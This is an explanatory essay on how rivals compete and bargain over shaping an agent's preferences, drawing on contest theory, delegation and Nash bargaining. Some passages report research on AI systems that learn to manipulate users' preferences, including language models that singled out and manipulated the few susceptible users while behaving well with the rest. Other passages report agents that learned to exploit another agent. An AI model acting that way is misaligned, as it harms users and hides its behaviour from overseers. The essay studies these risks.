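A system that seeks the highest score will avoid influencing Bob only if the engineers use his initial ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems which learn from clicks to recommend videos or posts are closest to using the ratings Bob gives at the time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is more like using the ratings he gives at the end, since people rate an answer after it may have influenced them.

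Initial ratings can fail too. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the engineers recorded his preferences, the system would keep him believing in them and try to restore his belief if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that used his initial preferences would coax him into becoming a poet and then keep him at it.

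Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards. One uses the preferences that the user would have developed without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but gives a system such as a therapy chatbot no reason to help users develop better preferences than they would have had anyway. Another standard permits only behaviour that every possible version of the user would find at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight standards either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is too cautious.

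Limiting how far ahead a system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead will avoid that mistake, but it may have an incentive to spend several steps changing what the user wants.

Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others tested a related danger by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users for better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest.

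Kanwal and Tran built on Carroll's framework in 2026. They propose that designers should govern how preferences change over time instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. Among other requirements, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the system should not manipulate people. This seems a better aim than serving whatever someone wanted on a particular day, but designers would still have to decide whether to count people's reflection before the change or after it.

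*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests a procedure that might help if the mind is digital. Its owners could save a copy before changing it, and let the copy approve or veto the change after seeing the effects. If Cal were a machine, an earlier Cal could look over a month of the thrifty Cal's purchases before deciding whether the new preference should stay. Ann's training would not have affected the earlier Cal's judgement. But the earlier Cal would still judge by its old preferences, and an earlier copy of a bigoted mind might veto a change that made the mind tolerant.

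### Voters made to order

Some minds might have no earlier preferences to consult, because their makers chose what they would want from the start. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if people become able to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society will have to modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on whether to allow a casino, with 400 in favour and 600 against. The casino's owner could win by persuading 101 opponents, or by creating 201 digital residents who love casinos, which would make the vote 601 to 600. In Kunievsky's model, persuasion becomes harder the further opinion has to move. But copies of a digital mind might all cost about the same, so the owner could outvote a much larger town by making more of them.

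The owner hasn't changed anyone's preferences, and the new residents sincerely want a casino. Parents also try to raise children who share their politics, but a child takes years to reach voting age and may come to disagree with them.

The town could refuse to let any digital mind vote, but that might be unjust. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They don't think equal moral status settles how much political power each should have. For example, the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies to give people less reason to make them.

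Makers could also distort a measure of welfare. If a government judged its success by average satisfaction, it could raise that average by creating a million minds that wanted only to count blades of grass and letting them do so. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds that might have much stronger claims to resources than humans have. People who wanted a larger share for their own side might then create such minds and give them preferences that suited that side.

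An AI system's approval of its own creation may not show that its life is going well. Bostrom and Shulman think that a system able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they also warn against creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, because its makers could have engineered its consent. To follow both pieces of advice, the makers would need a way to tell, without relying on the mind's approval, whether its life was going well.

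## What happens when rivals shape preferences without an agreement?

A casino owner who creates 201 digital supporters may provoke an opponent into creating 202 digital objectors. Much of each side's effort then cancels the other's. How badly off this leaves the two sides depends on whether the resources they spend are wasted or go to someone as pay, and on how the people or systems they influence respond to each other.

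### A contest for Cal

In a model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, rivals spend effort to win a prize, and each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. If Ann spends three hours trying to win Cal over and Ben spends one, Ann has a 75 per cent chance of success. Assume that the winner decides what Cal wants, that this is worth V to either owner, and that the loser gets nothing. If Ann spends x and Ben spends y, measured in the same units as V, Ann can expect

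V × x/(x + y) − x.

If Ann spends x and Ben spends y, spending slightly more raises Ann's chance of winning at a rate of y/(x + y)². She should therefore keep spending until V × y/(x + y)² = 1, where V is the value of the prize. Ben faces the same problem, so they spend equal amounts. Setting y = x gives V/(4x) = 1, so each spends V/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize, yet each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the same as if neither had spent anything.

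If they are fighting over one purchase worth 1, each spends 0.25 and expects a net gain of 0.25. If they are fighting over all ten, V is 10, and each spends 2.5 and expects a net gain of 2.5. Both would do better if each spent only 0.1, for an expected net gain of 4.9 each. But if Ben spent 0.1, Ann could spend 0.9, win with a probability of 90 per cent and expect a net gain of 8.1. People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. In a laboratory version that the economists Edward Millner and Michael Pratt reported in 1989, contestants' combined spending came to 56 per cent of the prize's value.

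In the model, reach alone also does not make influence over preferences more wasteful. Although one contest worth 10 is fiercer and people may notice it more, the owners lose 5 units in total, the same as in ten separate contests over purchases worth 1 each (10 × 0.5 = 5). If a contest over what Cal wants does more harm than ten contests over what Cal buys, the extra harm must come from something other than reach.

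The owners may dislike risk. In a single contest, each owner has a 50 per cent chance of losing all ten purchases. In ten separate contests, the chance of losing every one is about 1 in 1,000, and each owner has about a two-thirds chance of winning four to six. A risk-averse owner would therefore prefer the separate contests, but it is less clear whether she would spend more or less on winning the single contest.

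Whether a truce can hold also depends on whether the change in preferences is permanent. If Ann and Ben expect many small contests, tit-for-tat can keep a truce between them, as it could between Prude and Lewd. The truce gives each of them an average of 0.5 per purchase, compared with 0.25 if they fight. But if Ann permanently changed what Cal wants, Ben would have no later contest in which to retaliate.

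A contest over preferences can also extend to decisions that Cal used to make alone. Suppose Cal has always decided the café's music, the layout of the counter and two other small matters, and neither owner has tried to interfere. If whoever shapes Cal's preferences also determines these four decisions, and each is worth one unit to either owner, V rises from 10 to 14 and the owners' total spending rises from 5 to 7. Cal may also lose control of those decisions.

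Suppliers and customers might also join in, since they have reasons to care what Cal wants. With three equal rivals, the contest uses up two-thirds of the prize, and with ten it uses up 90 per cent. The waste also grows if a small lead in effort counts for more. If each person's chance of winning depends on the square of their effort, two equal rivals use up the whole prize.

### Owners who choose what their managers want

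Rivals can each shape the preferences of a different target, as the owners of competing firms do when they decide what their managers should aim for. The economist John Vickers showed in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985) that an owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by having a manager who doesn't care only about profit.

In his example, a firm has a market to itself and a newcomer is considering whether to enter. The newcomer will profit only if the existing firm doesn't fight. Say the existing firm earns 10 alone, 4 if it shares the market, and 2 if it fights. A manager who wanted profit would share, so the newcomer would enter. A manager who hated losing customers would fight, and a newcomer who knew this would stay away. The owners would then earn 10 instead of 4 because their manager's preferences differed from theirs.

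But the owners of a rival firm can do the same. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied two firms whose owners each reward a manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. The managers know each other's contracts when they decide how much to produce.

Suppose two firms produce q₁ and q₂ units, and the price exceeds the cost of making a unit by 1 − q₁ − q₂. If each manager cares only about profit, the first maximises q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂) by producing q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2, and the second does likewise. Each firm then produces 1/3 at a margin of 1/3 per unit, earning 1/9, or about 0.111.

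A manager who cares about sales as well acts as if each unit cost less to make than it does. If d₁ and d₂ are these imaginary savings, the first manager produces q₁ = (1 + d₁ − q₂)/2. Solving this together with the second manager's equation gives q₁ = (1 + 2d₁ − d₂)/3 and a true margin of (1 − d₁ − d₂)/3. The first owner therefore earns

(1 + 2d₁ − d₂)(1 − d₁ − d₂)/9.

The first owner's profit is highest when d₁ = (1 − d₂)/4. The second owner's best choice follows the same rule, so both choose d = 1/5. Each firm then produces 0.4 at a margin of 0.2 and earns only 0.08.

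The next table shows why neither owner goes back to rewarding profit alone. It gives one owner's earnings when each manager either cares only about profit or has the taste for sales calculated above.

| | Rival's manager wants only profit | Rival's manager also wants sales |
|---|---|---|
| Own manager wants only profit | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| Own manager also wants sales | 0.124 | 0.080 |

Whatever the rival does, an owner earns more by making the manager value sales. A rival manager who expects the other firm to produce a lot will produce less, because extra output would lower the price further. But when both owners try to make the other's manager cut back this way, both firms produce more and earn less than if neither had tried.

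Rivalry over what managers want hurts the parties here but helps their customers, because total output rises from 0.67 to 0.8 and the price falls. Fershtman and Judd count this as a gain in efficiency.

The owners could avoid the loss by each ordering a fixed output of 1/3. A manager with fixed orders cannot cut output, so the rival would gain nothing by hiring an aggressive one. But fixed orders work badly if demand or costs may change later, and then owners want managers who can respond. Shaping what someone wants guides choices nobody foresaw, but that flexibility also exposes the owners to each other's manipulation. The distortion is a problem when there are a few rivals. Fershtman and Judd found that it shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist has no reason for it.

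The result reverses if the firms sell different products and compete by setting prices. Suppose each firm sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and each unit costs 1 to make. If both managers want only profit, they charge 4 and each firm earns 18. An owner can do better by making the manager less keen on sales. The manager then charges more, so the rival loses fewer customers and its manager raises prices too. When both owners do this, the price rises to about 4.27 and each firm earns about 18.7, this time at the customers' expense. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise found that choosing managers' incentives makes firms more competitive when they set quantities and more collusive when they set prices.

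Owners who shape their managers' aims without an agreement can end up better or worse off, depending on whether the managers tend to back down from each other or follow each other's lead. But this contrast depends on how much control the owners have. According to Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, owners with enough control over their managers' incentives reach the same outcome whether the firms compete on price or quantity. In simple markets, owners have enough control if they can make a manager care about the rival's profit as well as the firm's own.

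Experiments give the theory mixed support. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004), owners could reward their managers for profit alone or add a sales bonus. They rarely chose the bonus, although theory predicted that they would. Their choice was sensible, because a bonus raises an owner's profit only if the rival's manager responds by producing less, as the theory predicts, and the managers in the experiment didn't respond that way. A later experiment, *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts*, confirmed some of the theory's predictions.

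A bonus also may not change what a manager prefers, since the manager may chase sales only for the money. Fershtman and Judd point out that an owner who wants more advertising could instead hire someone already known to favor aggressive advertising, but that owner would be selecting a preference rather than changing one. Still, the theory explains why a party might want a target to have aims that differ from the party's own.

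### Several people paying the same agent

In Tullock's contest, the rivals' effort is lost, but if Ann and Ben try to win Cal over with bonuses, Cal receives the money. Economists call it common agency when several principals try to influence one agent in this way.

Suppose Cal has to choose a coffee supplier and doesn't mind which. The cheapest supplier is worth 4 to Ann and nothing to Ben, the finest is worth 4 to Ben and nothing to Ann, and a mid-priced one is worth 3 to each. The mid-priced supplier is best for the group because its total value is 6. Ann and Ben, the owners, each tell Cal how much they will pay for each choice.

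Both owners can end up with no net gain. If each offers 4 for their favourite and nothing for the mid-priced supplier, Cal picks one of the favourites and collects 4. The owner who wins gains 4 and pays 4, and the other gets nothing. Neither can fix this alone, because Cal would need an offer of at least 4 to choose the mid-priced supplier, which is worth only 3 to either owner.

The outcome is better if the owners' offers are "truthful", meaning that the difference between any two of an owner's offers equals the difference in what those options are worth to that owner. For example, Ann might offer 2 for the cheapest supplier and 1 for the mid-priced one, while Ben offers 2 for the finest and 1 for the mid-priced one. Cal can then collect 2 from any choice and may as well pick the mid-priced supplier, which leaves each owner with a net gain of 2. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and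 Economic Influence* (1986), Bernheim and Whinston proved that, if everyone knows what everyone else wants, every equilibrium in a refined set that excludes failures like the first one leads to an efficient action.

An efficient outcome can still leave the rivals with nothing. The economists Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman showed this for lobbying in *Common Agency and Coordination* (1997). In their model, interest groups compete for favours from a government using only payments that don't distort the economy. The outcome is efficient, but the groups are caught in a prisoner's dilemma and the government takes all the gain. The same happens with Cal's ten purchases. Each owner will pay up to 1 to get their way on a purchase, so they bid each other up until Cal collects the full value every time.

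| How Ann and Ben compete over the ten purchases | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tries, and Cal tosses a coin | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Both spend effort that is then lost | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both offer Cal payments | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The table assumes that a payment is worth as much to Cal as it costs the owner. If so, bidding wastes nothing, but each owner would prefer the wasteful contest. Cal would prefer that they keep bidding, and so has a reason to prevent a truce.

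Bidding works less well when the owners can't see what they are paying for. Suppose both want a spotless kitchen but can observe only an inspector's rating, which depends partly on luck. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, proved that whatever Cal ends up doing, the rival owners together still pay the least that could get Cal to do it. But Cal does what is best for the group only if the owners, acting together, could get the ideal amount of cleaning for the same cost as if they could watch Cal work. That may be possible if Cal doesn't mind risk. If Cal does mind, pay that depends on a rating has to include extra for the risk, and owners who act separately will get a worse result than they could have arranged together.

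All these results take Cal's own preferences as given, and "efficient" means best for the owners and Cal together. If Ann first gets Cal to enjoy thrift so much that each cheap purchase is worth 2 to Cal, buying cheaply becomes efficient, because Cal's 2 plus Ann's 1 is more than Ben's 1. To get a high-quality purchase, Ben would then have to offer more than it is worth to him. Rivals who expect an auction therefore have a reason to influence Cal's preferences beforehand.

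### Agents that learn from each other

Cal may go back to tossing a coin once the payments stop, but a target that learns from rewards or criticism may keep its new habits. Language-model agents can learn this way from other agents, including agents that judge their work.

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, examined whether such judges pass on their preferences. Three copies of a DeepSeek model each had weights for five ways of answering a question, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. One copy produced two answers and another picked the better one. The first then raised the winning method's weight by 8 per cent and cut the losing method's by 4 per cent. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how much the weights had changed.

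Liu estimated that when the agents judged each other in a chain, only about 1 per cent of a judge's influence survived three steps. When all three agents judged one another, a standard measure of the variety in their answers fell by only 0.9 to 1.6 per cent. Three judges voting by majority moved an agent's weights 69 per cent less than a single judge did, which suggests that rival judges may partly cancel out each other's influence.

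Even these modest results may overstate how far preferences spread. When Liu replaced the judges with coin tosses, the weights moved about as much. The average movement on Liu's scale was 0.20 with real judges and 0.13 with coin tosses in one comparison, and 0.15 and 0.17 in another. Neither difference was statistically significant. The scale measures how far an agent's weights moved but not whether they moved towards what the judge preferred, so it cannot separate influence from random drift. Liu's claim that influence can "cascade" through a fully connected network has a similar weakness. As Liu acknowledges, any such network passes the mathematical threshold for a cascade if its agents influence each other at all.

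Deliberate steering had much larger effects in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. The shaper, the agent doing the steering, brought about cooperation when its payoffs favoured cooperation and exploited the other agent when they did not. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2, a small language model made by Google, and they played simple 20-round games. The other agent adjusted its behaviour after every game to increase its own reward, treating the shaper as a fixed part of its surroundings. The shaper saw a running count of the outcomes of five successive games and adjusted its behaviour only after the fifth. Training therefore favoured moves that changed how the other agent would play later, even if they lowered the shaper's reward at first.

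In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got 0. In the game of chicken, two players drive at each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The table shows average rewards per round after training, including for the stag hunt, in which both players do best by hunting together.

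| Game | Each agent without a shaper | Shaper | Other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the other agent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it learned to cooperate with a partner that nearly always defected. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the other agent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. Agents that started out less inclined to cooperate took longer to exploit but ended up with almost as little.

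The shaper's advantage seems to come from training that rewards it for the later effects of its moves, rather than from extra information alone. When the researchers gave an ordinary agent a count of earlier outcomes in the same game but trained it in the usual way, both players still ended up defecting and earning 1 each. However, the agents were small models that could answer only with a single word or letter, and each game offered just two moves. Agents that could talk to each other might be easier to steer, or better at noticing that someone was steering them.

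Only one agent in each pair was a shaper, so these experiments resemble Ann working on an unsuspecting Ben more than two owners competing for Cal. As in the cooperative games, the shaper changed what the other agent did but not its payoffs. The exploited agent may have acquired a taste for cooperating, or it may have wanted reward as much as ever and learned a poor way of getting it. Pairing it with a new partner and letting it keep learning would help to decide which. If it soon began to defect, it would be more like the woman who cancelled her holiday because of a bad forecast than the one who had come to love her garden.

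## Can the parties bargain over who shapes the preferences?

Ann and Ben use up half the value of the prize if they compete for Cal through effort alone, so both could gain from an agreement on how far each may shape what Cal wants. Bargaining theory predicts how they would divide that influence and explains why they might fail to agree even though both know that fighting is wasteful.

### The Nash bargaining solution

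The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), considered two people who can gain by cooperating but can do so in more than one way. Each possible agreement gives them a pair of utilities, and so does the disagreement point. Nash assumed that both are rational, know what the other wants and bargain equally well, and that their agreement meets four conditions:

- No other agreement is better for both of them.
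- If swapping the two people would leave the set of possible agreements unchanged, they gain equally.
- The agreement does not depend on the scale that represents each person's utility.
- Ruling out agreements that they would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice.

Exactly one rule meets all four. The two people choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

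To see why, we can rescale their utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the highest product is (1, 1). No agreement can then give them utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, they could hold a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and otherwise settle on (1, 1), and the product of their expected utilities would exceed 1, which is supposed to be the maximum. The possible agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no total exceeds 2. From that set, they would choose (1, 1), because it treats them alike and nothing is better for both. Removing the extra agreements does not change their choice.

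Let s be Ann's share of influence over Cal, meaning the fraction of decisions in which Cal comes to want what she wants. If we count winning every decision as a utility of 1, Ann gets s and Ben gets 1 − s. Call what they would get without a deal, their fallbacks, a and b. They then maximise (s − a)(1 − s − b). Raising s slightly changes this product at a rate of (1 − s − b) − (s − a), which is zero when

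s = (1 + a − b)/2.

Each owner gets their fallback, which is what they would get without a deal, plus half of what the deal saves. If both fallbacks are zero, Ann's share is 0.5. Her share is also 0.5 if the fallback is the contest for Cal, which leaves each owner with 0.25. But if Ann's fallback is zero and Ben's is 0.4, her share falls to 0.3.

The rule thus favors whoever can best withstand a failure to agree, whether or not that person would be a good influence on Cal. Ben's 0.4 might come from an old friendship with Cal, or from savings that let him wait while the café loses money.

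In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein reached a similar result by modelling the haggling itself. Two people take turns proposing how to split something, and a fraction d of its value survives each refusal. If a proposer can get x, the other person can get dx by refusing and proposing next, so the proposer must offer dx and keep x = 1 − dx. This gives x = 1/(1 + d), which is about 0.53 if d is 0.9 and approaches an even split as d approaches 1. Here too, the less patient person gets less. If d is 0.8 for Ann and 0.9 for Ben, Ann gets only about 0.36 even when she proposes first.

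Real negotiators are less predictable. Experiments have not consistently supported any one bargaining rule, and some people choose an easy solution that benefits both sides.

### Threats

Because s depends on the difference between a and b, Ann gains as much by lowering Ben's fallback as by raising her own. Suppose her fallback is 0.2 and his is 0.4, which gives her a share of 0.4. She threatens that if the talks fail, she will teach Cal so many contradictory rules that Cal can hardly work. This would reduce both fallbacks to 0.1. If Ben believes her, her share rises to 0.5 without her having to carry out the threat.

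Ben might not believe Ann's threat, since carrying it out would leave her 0.1 worse off. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) gives a solution for what is now called Nash's variable threat game, in which each player chooses a threat before bargaining and must carry it out if there is no deal. Ann has no such obligation, so her threat works only if she seems angry or stubborn enough to go through with it.

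*The Bargaining Problem* excludes threats like Ann's by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. People who share an assistant or a child can. A father who threatens to turn his daughter against her mother may get better terms from the mother, but the daughter will suffer if he carries out the threat.

### Trading across topics

Bargaining works best when the parties care about different things. Cal's preferences might cover two topics, suppliers and opening hours, to which Ann gives weights of 3 and 1 and Ben gives weights of 1 and 3. If Ann and Ben split influence over each topic evenly, each gets 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If Ann instead shapes Cal's preferences about suppliers and Ben shapes those about opening hours, each gets 3. Separated parents make a similar trade if one chooses the child's religious education and the other chooses the sports.

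Nash illustrated his rule with two men, Bill and Jack, who barter because they have no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other trade gives a higher product of the two gains. These numbers do not mean that Bill did better, because each man's utility has its own scale. If we doubled all of Jack's numbers, he would gain 10 and they would make the same trade.

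Preferences are harder to trade than books and bats, because changing one can change another. If Ann makes Cal thrifty about suppliers, Cal may also start to favour opening hours that save on wages. If this affects more than a third of the decisions about opening hours, Ben gets less than 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is what he would get from splitting both topics. The trade also brings no joint gain if the owners give the topics the same weights.

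### Why talks fail

Countries face a similar puzzle, because war destroys things they could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, described two countries in a dispute over something worth 1. If country A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting, both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.3 and 0.7 to war. Fearon asked why rational leaders might still fail to agree on one.

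Private information is a common reason that bargaining fails. Suppose Ann has a fallback of 0.1 and believes that Ben's is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. She can make only one offer, and he will accept anything at least as good as his fallback. If she offers 0.6, he will accept and she keeps 0.4. If she offers 0.2, she has an even chance of keeping 0.8 and otherwise gets 0.1, an average of 0.45. She therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the talks fail, even though a split of 0.7 for Ben and 0.3 for Ann would have left both better off than their fallbacks.

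Ben cannot solve this by telling Ann that his fallback is 0.6, because he would want her to think so even if it were 0.2. In a similar model, Fearon proved that announcements that do no direct harm to the side making them leave both the demand and the risk of war unchanged, provided that the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random. To convince Ann, Ben has to do something that would hurt him too much to be worthwhile if he were bluffing, such as letting the talks lapse for a month. Bluffing is easy in disputes over who influences preferences, since neither owner can readily observe how well Cal responds to the other.

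Another possible reason is indivisibility. The parties may be unable to divide what they are fighting over, such as whether Cal prefers tea or coffee. Fearon mentions abortion and which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, but he finds this explanation less convincing because people can usually take turns, draw lots or give way on one issue in return for another. Ann and Ben could toss a coin over Cal's taste in drinks, but they would need to trust each other to stop lobbying Cal if they lost.

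This commitment problem is especially serious when the deal itself makes one side stronger. Ann and Ben negotiate a new deal every month, and at first each would get 0.2 if talks failed. Their first deal gives each of them 0.5 but leaves the training to Ann, and by the end of the month Cal has come to favour her. If talks failed now, she would get 0.5 and Ben 0.1. The next deal therefore gives her (1 + 0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.7 and him 0.3.

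If Ben foresees this, he may refuse the first deal. Assume that refusing gives him 0.2 this month but keeps Cal neutral until an outside trainer arrives, after which he can expect 0.5 a month. Accepting Ann's deal gives him 0.5 this month and 0.3 in each later month. He would gain 0.3 now and lose 0.2 in each later month, so he should refuse if there are at least two later months. Ann could offer him more of this month's decisions, but with five or more later months, even all of them would not be enough. If no outside trainer were coming and refusing gave him 0.2 every month, he would do better to accept.

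Ann could promise to keep splitting the decisions evenly, but once Cal favoured her she would have no reason to keep that promise. Ben can foresee this even if he doesn't think she is unusually greedy. Fearon makes the same point about preventive war, in which a declining country attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

The closest parallel to Cal in Fearon's article is strategic territory, which countries value for its own sake and which also affects who would win the next war. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Cal's preferences are also both a prize and a source of strength. A single order of beans is only a prize, because buying it cheaply does not change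 either owner's fallback. The commitment problem arises whenever winning now makes it easier to win later, whether the parties are competing over an outcome, such as territory, or over influence on someone's preferences.

### Losing by small steps

Such a problem need not lead to war. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two countries that repeatedly divide territory, and each division sets the odds of victory in the next round. If those odds change smoothly with territory, the countries never fight. Instead, one of them makes a series of small concessions, because each demand is just small enough that giving in is no worse than fighting. War can break out if the odds jump, for example when one side gains a foothold beyond a mountain range.

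How far the concessions go depends on how strongly territory affects military power. If the effect is small, the two sides approach a stable balance, but if it is large, the side that starts out weaker can lose everything or nearly everything.

A simplified version for the café shows the same pattern. Ann and Ben make a new Nash bargain each month without looking ahead, and Ann starts with a share of 0.6. The gap between their fallbacks is a fixed multiple of the previous month's gap between their shares, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows Ann's share.

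| Multiple | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

If Cal's loyalties respond weakly, Ann's early lead fades. If they respond strongly, Ben loses all his influence within five months, although the owners reach an agreement every time.

Fearon suggests that political parties may face a similar problem when they negotiate over an electoral system, since the system they choose will affect their strength in later negotiations. A party that agrees to let its rival run the schools or the state broadcaster has even more to fear, because the rival may change what the party's own future voters want.

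### Making a deal last

Time limits are one remedy. If Cal is a machine, Ann and Ben can agree to reset it at the end of every month. This returns their fallbacks to 0.2 and gives each of them 0.5 in the next bargain. They can't reset a human assistant, but they could take turns training one.

A long future together makes a deal easier to enforce, as with tit-for-tat. But in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that it can also make a deal harder to reach, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last for years. Short deals lower the stakes of each negotiation, but Ann and Ben must negotiate more often.

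The side that is about to gain strength may also want to limit its gain. Fearon notes that a rising country can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving up some of the sources of its new power. European powers that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Ann could likewise let Ben do half the training. If this kept their fallbacks equal, he would have no reason to refuse the first deal.

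A veto over changes to Cal protects each owner from being outmanoeuvred, but it favours whoever likes Cal as Cal is now. Suppose Cal already sides with Ann in 70 per cent of decisions and either owner can block any change. Ann's fallback is then 0.7 and the other owner's is 0.3, which leaves nothing to bargain over, so Ann keeps her 0.7. Vetoes are fairer if the owners adopt them while Cal is still neutral.

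Ben would be less exposed to Cal's favouritism if he and Ann could hire separate assistants. If each could get 0.4 that way, Cal's favouring Ann would raise her share in the next bargain only to (1 + 0.5 − 0.4)/2 = 0.55, instead of 0.7. This works well if the assistants have separate jobs, but badly if they get in each other's way. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines a couple who can't agree on what their domestic robot should do and end up with robots that quarrel on their behalf. For countries, the equivalent would be a race to build competing military AI systems, with less time to make each one safe. Critch therefore wants to make it easier to negotiate over a shared system, because parties are more likely to give up on bargaining when it is harder.

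### Disagreement about what is fair

Ann and Ben might trust each other completely and still disagree about which bargain is fair. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a solution other than Nash's. Under their rule, each person gets the same fraction of the most they could gain. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the rule drops Nash's condition that ruling out unchosen agreements should not change the outcome. It instead requires a form of monotonicity, which roughly means that new opportunities should not leave anyone worse off.

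If the owners' utilities are s and 1 − s, the two rules give the same result. Their results can differ if some splits are impossible, or if one owner cares most about having at least a little influence. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through an example of the second case, in which one person's utility is the square root of their share. The table gives Ben this utility and adds a case in which the landlord won't let Cal side with Ann more than half the time. All fallbacks are zero, and the numbers are Ann's utility followed by Ben's.

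| Situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Any split is possible | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Ann can get at most 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Ben's utility is √(1 − s) | 0.67, 0.58 | 0.62, 0.62 |

The landlord's limit makes no difference under the Nash rule, since the owners would have split the decisions evenly without it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Ann loses a third of her share because the largest share she could get has halved. She can reasonably object to this loss, since the landlord ruled out only outcomes she was never going to get.

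Ben can also object to the Nash rule. Suppose the owners can give everything to Ann, give everything to Ben, or reach a compromise worth 0.75 to each, and can also hold lotteries among these. Both rules select the compromise. A new supplier then adds an option that gives Ann 1 and Ben 0.7. The Nash rule now selects that option, so Ben is worse off even though the supplier only added options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them about 0.77.

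*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) compares the two rules and concludes that Nash's may be a good Schelling point, an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. That would help people coordinate without talking, but it doesn't show that the rule is fair.

Such disagreements can keep AI systems from cooperating, even when separate developers have trained each of them to cooperate. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) used a game in which three reasonable standards of fairness give different answers. Two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

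| Standard | What the players should do | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Choose Bach | 4 and 1 |
| Best for the worse-off player | Choose Stravinsky | 2 and 2 |
| Highest product (Nash) | Toss a coin | 3 and 1.5 |

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In bargaining games they did somewhat worse even when both followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse when they followed different ones. In a game about collecting coins, some agents treated a partner's different standard as cheating and punished it.

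The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable standards and let it switch when its partner seemed to be following a different one. Cooperation improved greatly, and in the repeated concert game it failed only if the two agents' lists had nothing in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit. An agent that would accept either the highest total or a more equal split ended up with the equal split whenever its partner would accept nothing else. Each side therefore has a reason to be stubborn, but if both are, neither gets anything.

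These agents knew each other's payoffs and had only a few standards to choose from, which should have made agreement easier than it is for people. People can also influence one another's standards of fairness. Ann might persuade Ben that the highest total is the only fair aim, and then win later bargains without threats.

### Should Cal have a say?

Lewd and Prude's contract bound only the two men who signed it, but Ann and Ben's deal would change Cal, who has so far had no part in the bargain. In Nash's model, a deal is efficient if no other deal is better for both bargainers, even if it makes Cal miserable. All the bargainers' wishes also count, including any wish to hurt Cal.

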